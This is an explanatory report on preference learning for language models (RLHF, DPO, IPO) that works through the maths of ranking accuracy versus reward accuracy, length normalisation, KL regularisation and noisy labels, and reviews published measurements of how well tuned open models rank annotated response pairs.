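# Do preference learning algorithms recover the rankings in their training data?

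## What would it mean for a model to learn a preference ranking?

Preference learning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model using comparisons between responses. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Neither of these earlier stages provides explicit information that one answer is better than another. Preference data add this information. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers train on these marks in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate scoring model to the marks and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues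 introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it is easy to check whether a trained model gives the better response in a pair a higher probability than the worse one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the tuned models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. Whether that is a failure of training depends on what "learning the ranking" means, because a model can learn the ranking of a pair under one reasonable definition and fail to learn it under another.

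### Preference data and the probability of a response

One item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The preferences can come from hired raters, a language model or website users' votes. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a crowdworker's choice between them. In UltraFeedback, another common dataset, GPT-4 rated the responses. In Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit threads, a reply counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other reply but received more upvotes.

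When several people judge the same pair, $\alpha(x, y_1, y_2)$ is the share who chose $y_1$, and the majority's choice becomes $y_w$. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used a single rater or published only the majority verdict. So $\alpha$ is usually missing, and a pair on which raters split 51 to 49 looks the same in the data as one on which they all agreed.

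On the model's side, a response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

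A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, or a log-probability of about −2.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If two responses differ by one nat, one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Researchers can score a response without having the model generate it. They feed in the prompt and the finished text and read off the probability of each token, so they can test a model on pairs that other models or people wrote.

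### The Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF objective

To turn marks into a training signal, both methods need an assumption about where the marks come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ for each response, and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

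where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can fix the differences between scores and never their absolute level.

RLHF estimates the scores with a reward model $r_\phi$. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it to make the observed marks as likely as possible, which means minimising

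$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Then comes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second, frozen copy serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference model:

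$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The penalty helps because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Sampling text is not differentiable, so developers usually optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

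### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reinforcement learning step has a closed-form answer, at least on paper. Take any reward function $r$ and define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For each prompt, the RLHF objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*]$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

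This does not help directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But one can solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Substituting this reward into the model, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models and no reward model. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy, ask that it make the observed marks likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

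$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: take the policy's probability of the response, divide it by the reference model's, and multiply the log of the result by $\beta$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin, the reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Chen and colleagues regroup its four probabilities by model instead of by response (the formula omits the prompt $x$ for brevity):

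$$\text{reward margin} = \beta\Bigg(\underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}}_{\text{policy's log-ratio}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}}_{\text{reference log-ratio}}\Bigg).$$

The policy's log-ratio is positive when the policy gives the better response more probability. The reference log-ratio puts the responses in the opposite order, so it is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. It stays constant during training. At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the two terms cancel, the margin is zero, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every pair, however well or badly the starting model ranks it. After that, the loss depends only on how far the policy's log-ratio has moved from its starting value.

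### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Each side of this split suggests its own test. Ranking accuracy, which uses only the policy, is the share of pairs for which $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which the preferred response has the higher reward. In RLHF, that reward comes from the reward model, so reward accuracy describes a different network from the one users talk to. In DPO, the reward is the implicit reward, and a pair counts as correct if its reward margin is above zero.

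Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the DPO version under the name "contextual preference accuracy", with half credit for ties. They restate it without any mention of reward. A pair is a success if

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

that is, if training has shifted the odds towards the better response, wherever those odds began.

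Suppose the reference model gives the worse response in a pair a log-probability 10 nats higher than the better response, and DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces this gap to 4 nats.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-ratio (nats) | −10 | −4 |
| Reference log-ratio (nats) | 10 | 10 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.6 |
| Implied chance of preferring the better response | 50% | 65% |
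| DPO loss on the pair | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| How many times likelier the worse response is | about 22,000 | about 55 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (-4 + 10) = 0.6$, so this pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, but it is a failure under ranking accuracy because the policy still gives the worse response about 55 times the probability of the better one. Conversely, if the reference model had favoured the *better* response by 10 nats and training had reduced that lead to 4, the margin would be −0.6, and the pair would be a failure under reward accuracy even though the policy ranked it correctly.

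The margin also doesn't show how the six-nat difference arose. The better response may have become more probable, the worse one may have become less probable, or both may have lost probability, with the worse one losing more.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update as increasing the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses. Strictly, this is a claim about a direction of change, which reward accuracy measures. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the final order of the responses, which only ranking accuracy measures. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because the deployed system samples its text from $\pi_\theta$ and not from the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to the reference model.

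That argument has some force, but less than it may seem to. If two responses of 100 tokens average one nat of surprisal per token, each has a probability of around $e^{-100}$, and users will essentially never see either of them. When the model is generating text, the order of those two probabilities matters only as a clue to how the model treats the responses it does produce. The order matters directly when somebody uses the model's probabilities to choose between given texts. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work, and don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They point out that a model could learn to classify preference pairs well and still write poorly.

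### Win rate

Most developers judge a tuned model by what it writes. They have it answer a set of prompts, then ask a judge whether each answer is better than one from a comparison model. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the tuned model's answer. This test need not include the annotated responses $y_w$ and $y_l$, though Rafailov and colleagues did use the dataset's preferred responses as the opponent in their dialogue experiments.

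A win rate therefore depends on the opponent and the judge as well as on the model. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used win-rate benchmark, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Researchers check automated judges against human ones, but human judges are expensive and often disagree with each other. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model, and human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary better captured the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked about concision, so changing the judge's instructions reversed the winner. Two humans agreed on 65% of these judgements, about as often as a human agreed with GPT-4.

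Part of the problem was that GPT-4, given the simpler prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. AlpacaEval 2 now includes a length-controlled win rate designed to correct for verbosity, and the correction can be large. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists a raw win rate of 38.1% and a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% for Google's Gemma-2-9B-it.

### Orders of three or more responses

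All of the measures so far compare two responses or two systems. Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt, and "the ranking" can then mean their complete order. The Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for two responses, treats this ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, choosing each response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$. $Z(x)$ cancels here as well, so Rafailov and colleagues could derive a DPO loss for full rankings.

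Chen and colleagues test for an exact match: the policy's probabilities must rank all the responses in the annotated order. This is far stricter than the pairwise test. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 4% of the time. A policy that only swaps two neighbouring responses gets five of the six pairs right but has an exact-match score of zero on that prompt. Scores from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

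A policy that ranks every pair among several responses correctly also ranks the whole set correctly, because it assigns each response a probability and numbers can always be ordered. But annotators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case there is no order for a model to recover. Bradley–Terry requires more than the absence of such cycles. As Wills and colleagues note, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A must sum to zero.

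### Why length matters

Every token's probability is at most 1, so each additional token either lowers the log-probability of a response or leaves it unchanged. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities for this reason alone. The same effect occurs in multiple-choice testing, where the answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that this procedure may often default to the shortest answer when the answers differ in length. In preference data, the preferred response is usually the longer one, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the effect of length lowers ranking accuracy.

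The common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\big).$$

This is the average log-probability per token, so length alone no longer lowers a response's score. (Some evaluators divide by bytes instead, so that the result does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.) The original DPO does not normalise. SimPO, a variant by Meng and colleagues, uses the policy's normalised log-probability as its reward and drops the reference model, so its reward accuracy is the same as its length-normalised ranking accuracy. Developers have adopted normalisation. For example, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses that includes a version of DPO.

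Normalisation makes ranking accuracy harder to interpret. The normalised quantity is no longer strictly a probability, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how to sample text from it, which weakens the link to the model's behaviour that attracted them to ranking accuracy. They report ranking accuracy both with and without normalisation.

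Normalising by length can change whether a pair counts as correctly ranked. Suppose that in the example above the worse response has 100 tokens, the better one has 120, and the reference model gives both an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token. The totals are −50 and −60, so the 10-nat gap comes entirely from length. If training raises the better response to −54 and leaves the other unchanged, the better response is still 4 nats behind, as in the original example, and the unnormalised ranking is still wrong. But the better response now averages −0.45 per token against −0.50 for the worse one, so the normalised ranking is right.

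## Would perfect training produce the right ranking?

In the 10-nat example above, DPO training left the worse response 4 nats ahead. If about 65% of raters prefer the better response, that policy is already optimal for the pair, and further training in the same direction would increase the expected loss.

### The optimal odds

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of all raters would choose $y_w$ over $y_l$. Averaged over those raters, the DPO loss on a pair with reward margin $m$ is

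$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - \alpha$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(m) = \alpha$, or $m = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The best margin is therefore the log-odds that a rater picks the better response. The margin is also $\beta$ times the sum of the policy's log-ratio and the reference log-ratio. Dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

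$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Chen and colleagues state the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

RLHF leads to the same formula because $Z(x)$ cancels from the ratio of two responses' optimal probabilities, and under the Bradley–Terry model their true rewards differ by $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$.

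The result assumes that the training data contain the true share for each pair, and that the model can fit each pair without changing its fit to the others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the link between rewards and optimal policies for a "tabular" policy, one whose probability for each response can be adjusted separately. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may be unable to reach this optimum however well its developers train it.

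### Idealised ranking accuracy

The optimal policy ranks a pair correctly when its log-ratio is positive. If $c$ is the reference log-ratio, that is, the size of the reference model's error in nats, the condition is

$$c < \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset that meet this condition. The table shows the largest reference error that perfect training can correct.

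| Share of raters preferring the better response | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4 nats | 0.4 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 60% | 41 nats | 4.1 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 75% | 110 nats | 11 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 90% | 220 nats | 22 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 99% | 460 nats | 46 nats | 4.6 nats |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the majority must exceed 73% to correct the 10-nat error. The idealised ranking accuracy approaches the reference model's ranking accuracy as $\beta$ grows, and approaches 100% on pairs with a clear majority as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

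Because the calculation needs individual votes, Chen and colleagues used the validation split of Alpaca Farm, where four raters judged each pair. They didn't know $\beta$ for many models, so they tried five values between 0.01 and 10. The four tuned models they checked fell 19 to 59 percentage points below the median of the resulting figures.

They also report a length-normalised version, which puts the reference model's normalised probabilities into the same formula. This is harder to justify for ordinary DPO, because the formula fixes only the difference between the two responses' total log-probabilities. When the responses differ in length, comparing their per-token averages requires both totals. The normalised figure is instead the optimum of a length-normalised DPO loss.

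### Why the optimum can keep a wrong order

A prompt with only two possible responses shows the trade-off in the RLHF objective. Suppose the reference model gives the better response a probability of 10%, 75% of raters prefer it, and $\beta = 1$. If the worse response has a reward of zero, the better one has a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective |
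|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference model) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 25% (optimum) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 1.19 | −0.37 |

The optimal policy raises the probability of the better response from 10% to only 25%. An even split would score lower than leaving the model untrained, because the penalty would exceed the gain in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is a tenth as large, and the optimal policy gives the better response a probability above 99.9%.

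The strength of a given $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that DPO's $\beta$ is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of annotator noise. If annotators are noisier, the same 75% vote implies a larger difference in underlying reward, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference policy at the same KL coefficient. The standard Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise scale at 1, so this dependence doesn't appear in it.

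### A flaw, or regularisation doing its job?

Chen and colleagues describe "fundamental flaws in RLHF and DPO" that keep ranking accuracy low even on the training data. The formula gives this reading some support. Developers use preference training to change the reference model's behaviour, but at any fixed level of rater agreement, the reference model's largest errors are the ones that survive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and make a similar complaint, that DPO depends on a good reference model in situations where developers have reason to think it is poor.

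The other reading treats the reference model as a Bayesian prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the RLHF optimum has the form of a posterior that updates this prior, with the reward as the evidence. In the log version of the formula above, the policy's log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus a term for the raters' evidence, so a strong prior can outweigh modest evidence, as in any Bayesian update. The KL term also prevents the policy from collapsing onto high-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce varied text.

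*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers can set the strength of the penalty according to how much they trust the reward. It also mentions experiments by Gao and colleagues that weaken the practical case for the penalty. At the same distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty led to a higher score from the reward model but no gain in true reward.

The Bayesian account explains the form of the optimum, but it doesn't show that any particular wrong order is worth keeping. The reference model's probabilities are a prior over which text is likely to appear, and they depend on length and wording as well as quality. If a response's log-probability is 10 nats lower because it has 20 more tokens, that is no reason to think the response is worse.

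At the optimum, the implicit reward still ranks the texts as most raters did. The reward margin equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is positive whenever a majority prefers $y_w$, so reward accuracy is 100% however bad the reference model is. The wrong order therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to rank texts by the policy's raw probabilities. Anyone who also has the reference model can recover the right order from the implicit reward.

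Yang and colleagues accept that a wrong order can be the best trade-off in RLHF but call it a flaw in DPO. They argue that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum ranks a pair wrongly. This is hard to reconcile with DPO's derivation, which only requires the optimal policy to favour the better response more than the reference model does. The optimal policy always does so when a majority prefers that response, even if it doesn't rank that response first. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the reward-model loss has a minimum at finite rewards. The two methods can have different optima when that condition fails, as it does when one response in a pair is always preferred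 in the data.

### One vote is not certainty

When a dataset records one verdict per pair, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, the averaged loss at $\alpha = 1$. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. In the odds formula, $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ is infinite, and so is any positive power of it. DPO therefore pushes the odds between the two responses towards infinity, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ affects only how quickly this happens.

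Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses and no prompt. Their data contained one comparison for each pair and implied a complete order. They trained for 18,000 steps at several regularisation strengths, and each time DPO converged on a policy that always chose the top-ranked response. They also warn that a response that never wins a comparison loses all its probability. Such responses are likely to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

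In principle, perfect training on single votes would correct every ranking error in the reference model and reach 100% ranking accuracy on the training labels, but it would also learn the labels that are wrong. If 80% of raters prefer one response, a single vote goes to the other response one time in five, and DPO then pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for noisy labels, describes DPO as turning the error into "a direct gradient on the policy".

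A figure of 80% is realistic. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. Two raters agree with probability $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, so if every pair were equally contested, 68% agreement would correspond to $\alpha = 0.8$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that value of $\alpha$ justifies moving the log-ratio by about 14 nats.

Single votes can still train a model well if it learns from many similar pairs at once. When the votes in four out of five of those pairs favour the same kind of response, the average loss is close to the loss for $\alpha = 0.8$, and a model that cannot memorise each pair will settle near the corresponding margin. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that DPO's optimal margin is the log-odds of the *recorded* label, so recording errors change it.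 If one label in ten is flipped at random, a true share of 80% is recorded as 74%, and the 14-nat shift falls to about 10.5 nats.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's vote as $\alpha = 1$, but their own calculation has a milder form of the same problem. When all four Alpaca Farm raters agreed, they set $\alpha$ to 0.999 to avoid dividing by zero. With that value and $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training can overturn an error of 69 nats. But four raters will all choose the majority's response 41% of the time even if its true share is only 80%. The idealised ranking accuracy is therefore probably too high, and part of the shortfall they measured may come from setting $\alpha$ so close to 1.

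RLHF has some protection against labels that treat a preference as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit these labels and assign finite rewards where the exact optimum would be infinite. Because the rewards are finite, the KL penalty can keep the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection, although early stopping can partly replace it.

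### A fixed margin: identity preference optimisation

To keep the penalty effective, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). Where DPO and RLHF in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit, IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, its loss on a labelled pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

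where $\tau$ is the KL coefficient and plays the role of $\beta$. The loss is zero when the policy's log-ratio exceeds the reference model's by exactly $\frac{1}{2\tau}$, and it rises again if the policy goes further. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, this target is the same for every pair, however clear or doubtful the preference.

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is a 5-nat shift toward the better response. If the reference model favours the worse response by 8 nats, the policy reaches zero loss while still favouring it by 3, which makes the worse response about 20 times as probable. Chen and colleagues prove that zero IPO loss guarantees a *wrong* ranking whenever the reference error exceeds $\frac{1}{2\tau}$. For smaller errors, a low enough loss guarantees a right one. If the reference error is 3 nats, zero loss gives the better response a 2-nat lead, and any loss up to 4 leaves it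 at least as probable as the worse one.

If the data include votes on both sides of a pair, and the pair is fitted on its own, the shift that minimizes the average squared error is $\frac{2\alpha - 1}{2\tau}$. The next table compares this shift with DPO's when both coefficients are 0.1.

| Share of raters preferring the better response | Optimal shift under DPO | Optimal shift under IPO |
|---|---|---|
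| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1 nat |
| 75% | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 100% | unlimited | 5 nats |

IPO thus avoids DPO's runaway odds but corrects fewer of the reference model's errors. Developers can lower $\tau$ to enlarge the margin, and any value below 0.0625 would correct the 8-nat error. But the same $\tau$ applies to every pair, so lowering it also moves the policy further from the reference model on pairs that were already in the right order.

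## How well do tuned models rank the annotated pairs?

Chen and colleagues tested released models and found that most tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The two DPO models with a public starting point ranked pairs about as well as that starting point did.

### The test on open models

Chen and colleagues needed access to each model's probabilities, so they used models with public weights. They list 14 models in their tables but give the total as 16 in the text. Seven of the 14, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemma 7B (2024), had only pretraining, and another three had supervised fine-tuning as well. The other four had preference training. Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B were trained with DPO, and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT with RLHF.

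The pairs came from six datasets, with 1,000 examples sampled at random from each. Four of the datasets appeared earlier in this report: HH-RLHF (only its helpfulness part is used here), UltraFeedback, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and Alpaca Farm, which has four human votes per pair. Stack Exchange Preferences ranks the answers to a question by their upvotes and by whether the site marked one as selected. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise consists of machine-written prompts and responses.

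The table gives the four tuned models' scores on the datasets with two responses per prompt. The first figure in each cell is length-normalised and the second is raw, comparing the total probabilities of the two responses. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Zephyr DPO | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 2 Chat | Gemma IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 50.9 / 46.5 | 51.4 / 46.1 | 52.0 / 46.2 | 52.5 / 46.7 |
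| SHP (test) | 42.5 / 23.4 | 45.3 / 23.4 | 43.9 / 23.1 | 44.1 / 24.2 |
| Alpaca Farm (validation) | 54.3 / 42.1 | 53.4 / 42.1 | 53.4 / 40.2 | 55.6 / 39.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J (training) | 95.1 / 79.6 | 94.4 / 77.7 | 94.5 / 75.4 | 56.6 / 76.5 |

Accuracy measured on a sample of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the normalised HH-RLHF scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The normalised Alpaca Farm scores are slightly better than guessing, and the SHP scores are clearly worse.

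Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is the exception, but it isn't evidence that preference training works. GPT-2, which has had no preference training at all, scores 81.5% on it after normalisation, and the other pretrained models score between 88% and 94%. Whatever separates the better response from the worse one in this dataset, ordinary next-word prediction already picks it up. (Gemma IT's 56.6% is an outlier that Chen and colleagues don't explain.)

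They also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses alone, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They don't find this surprising, because such training never shows the model which response was worse.

### How much of the score is length?

Response length is a more likely explanation for a raw score of 23% than a model having learned the opposite of what people prefer. On the SHP test pairs, all 14 models have raw scores between 23.1% and 24.8%, with GPT-2 in the middle at 23.9%. On HH-RLHF, the range is 45.5% to 46.7%. Models that differ this much in size, age and training would be unlikely to have such similar scores if the scores depended on how well they distinguish better responses from worse ones. The scores would be similar if each model nearly always gave the longer response the lower total probability, because each score would then be roughly the share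 of pairs in which the preferred response is shorter.

Normalisation removes this penalty, but it can introduce a bias towards longer responses. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. This correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they put the responses in the same order. It was 0.59 for their DPO model and 0.34 for their SimPO model, with the SFT model similar to SimPO, so longer responses tended to have higher averages. If the same is true of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, normalised scores slightly overstate ranking accuracy on data where people preferred the longer response, and length may also partly explain the 53–56% on Alpaca Farm.

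The choice of pairs matters even more. All 14 models score between 56% and 60% on SHP's training split after normalisation, and between 41% and 45% on its test split. GPT-2 is three years older than the dataset, so it can't have learned the training examples, yet its score also drops, from 56.9% to 40.6%. The two splits must therefore contain different kinds of pairs.

A tuned model's ranking accuracy alone therefore shows rather little about what preference training did. Comparing it with the model's accuracy on the same dataset before preference training is much more informative.

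### Before and after DPO

Zephyr and Tulu 2 allow this comparison, because the tables include both the SFT model and the DPO model trained from it.

| Dataset | Zephyr, normalised | Zephyr, raw | Tulu 2, normalised | Tulu 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (training) | 55.6 → 55.4 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 54.6 → 54.0 | 46.3 → 46.2 |
| HH-RLHF (test) | 49.5 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 46.7 → 46.1 |
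| SHP (training) | 57.6 → 56.7 | 35.3 → 35.2 | 59.3 → 59.3 | 35.3 → 35.3 |
| SHP (test) | 43.9 → 42.5 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 | 23.4 → 23.4 |
| Alpaca Farm | 54.5 → 54.3 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3 → 95.1 | 78.9 → 79.6 | 94.3 → 94.4 | 77.8 → 77.7 |

DPO had essentially no effect on how these models rank these pairs. No score changes by more than 1.4 points, and of the twelve normalised scores, five rise, six fall and one stays the same.

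The evidence on RLHF is more limited. The test includes no SFT-only version of Llama 2 Chat or Gemma IT, so they can only be compared with the pretrained models, which doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat, the normalised score on Alpaca Farm rises from 53.0% to 53.4%, while the raw score falls from 42.1% to 40.2%.

Zephyr's developers fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. None of the datasets in the table supplied its preference pairs. The table shows that training on GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback did not help Zephyr rank Reddit replies or answers that people had judged. It doesn't show whether Zephyr learned to rank the pairs in its own training data, so it may not show a failure of DPO. Chen and colleagues say nobody has documented which preference data went into training many of the other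 models, so it isn't clear which of these tests used pairs the models had trained on.

### Ordering four responses

Of the datasets in the test, Zephyr was trained only on UltraFeedback. On this dataset, Chen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it ranked all four responses to a prompt in the same order as the annotations, which random guessing would do 4.2% of the time.

| Model | Normalised | Raw |
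|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before DPO | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Tulu 2, before DPO | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Tulu 2, after DPO | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Range over all 14 models | 2.1–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

Zephyr's 3.5% is the best result of any model, but it is still below the 4.2% expected by chance. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the normalised improvement from DPO amounts to 35 correct orders instead of 27. Each count has a standard error of between five and six, so the improvement could easily be noise. The raw scores are too far below chance to be noise. Length is again the likely cause, since GPT-4 may well have rated longer responses higher while every model gave them lower total probabilities.

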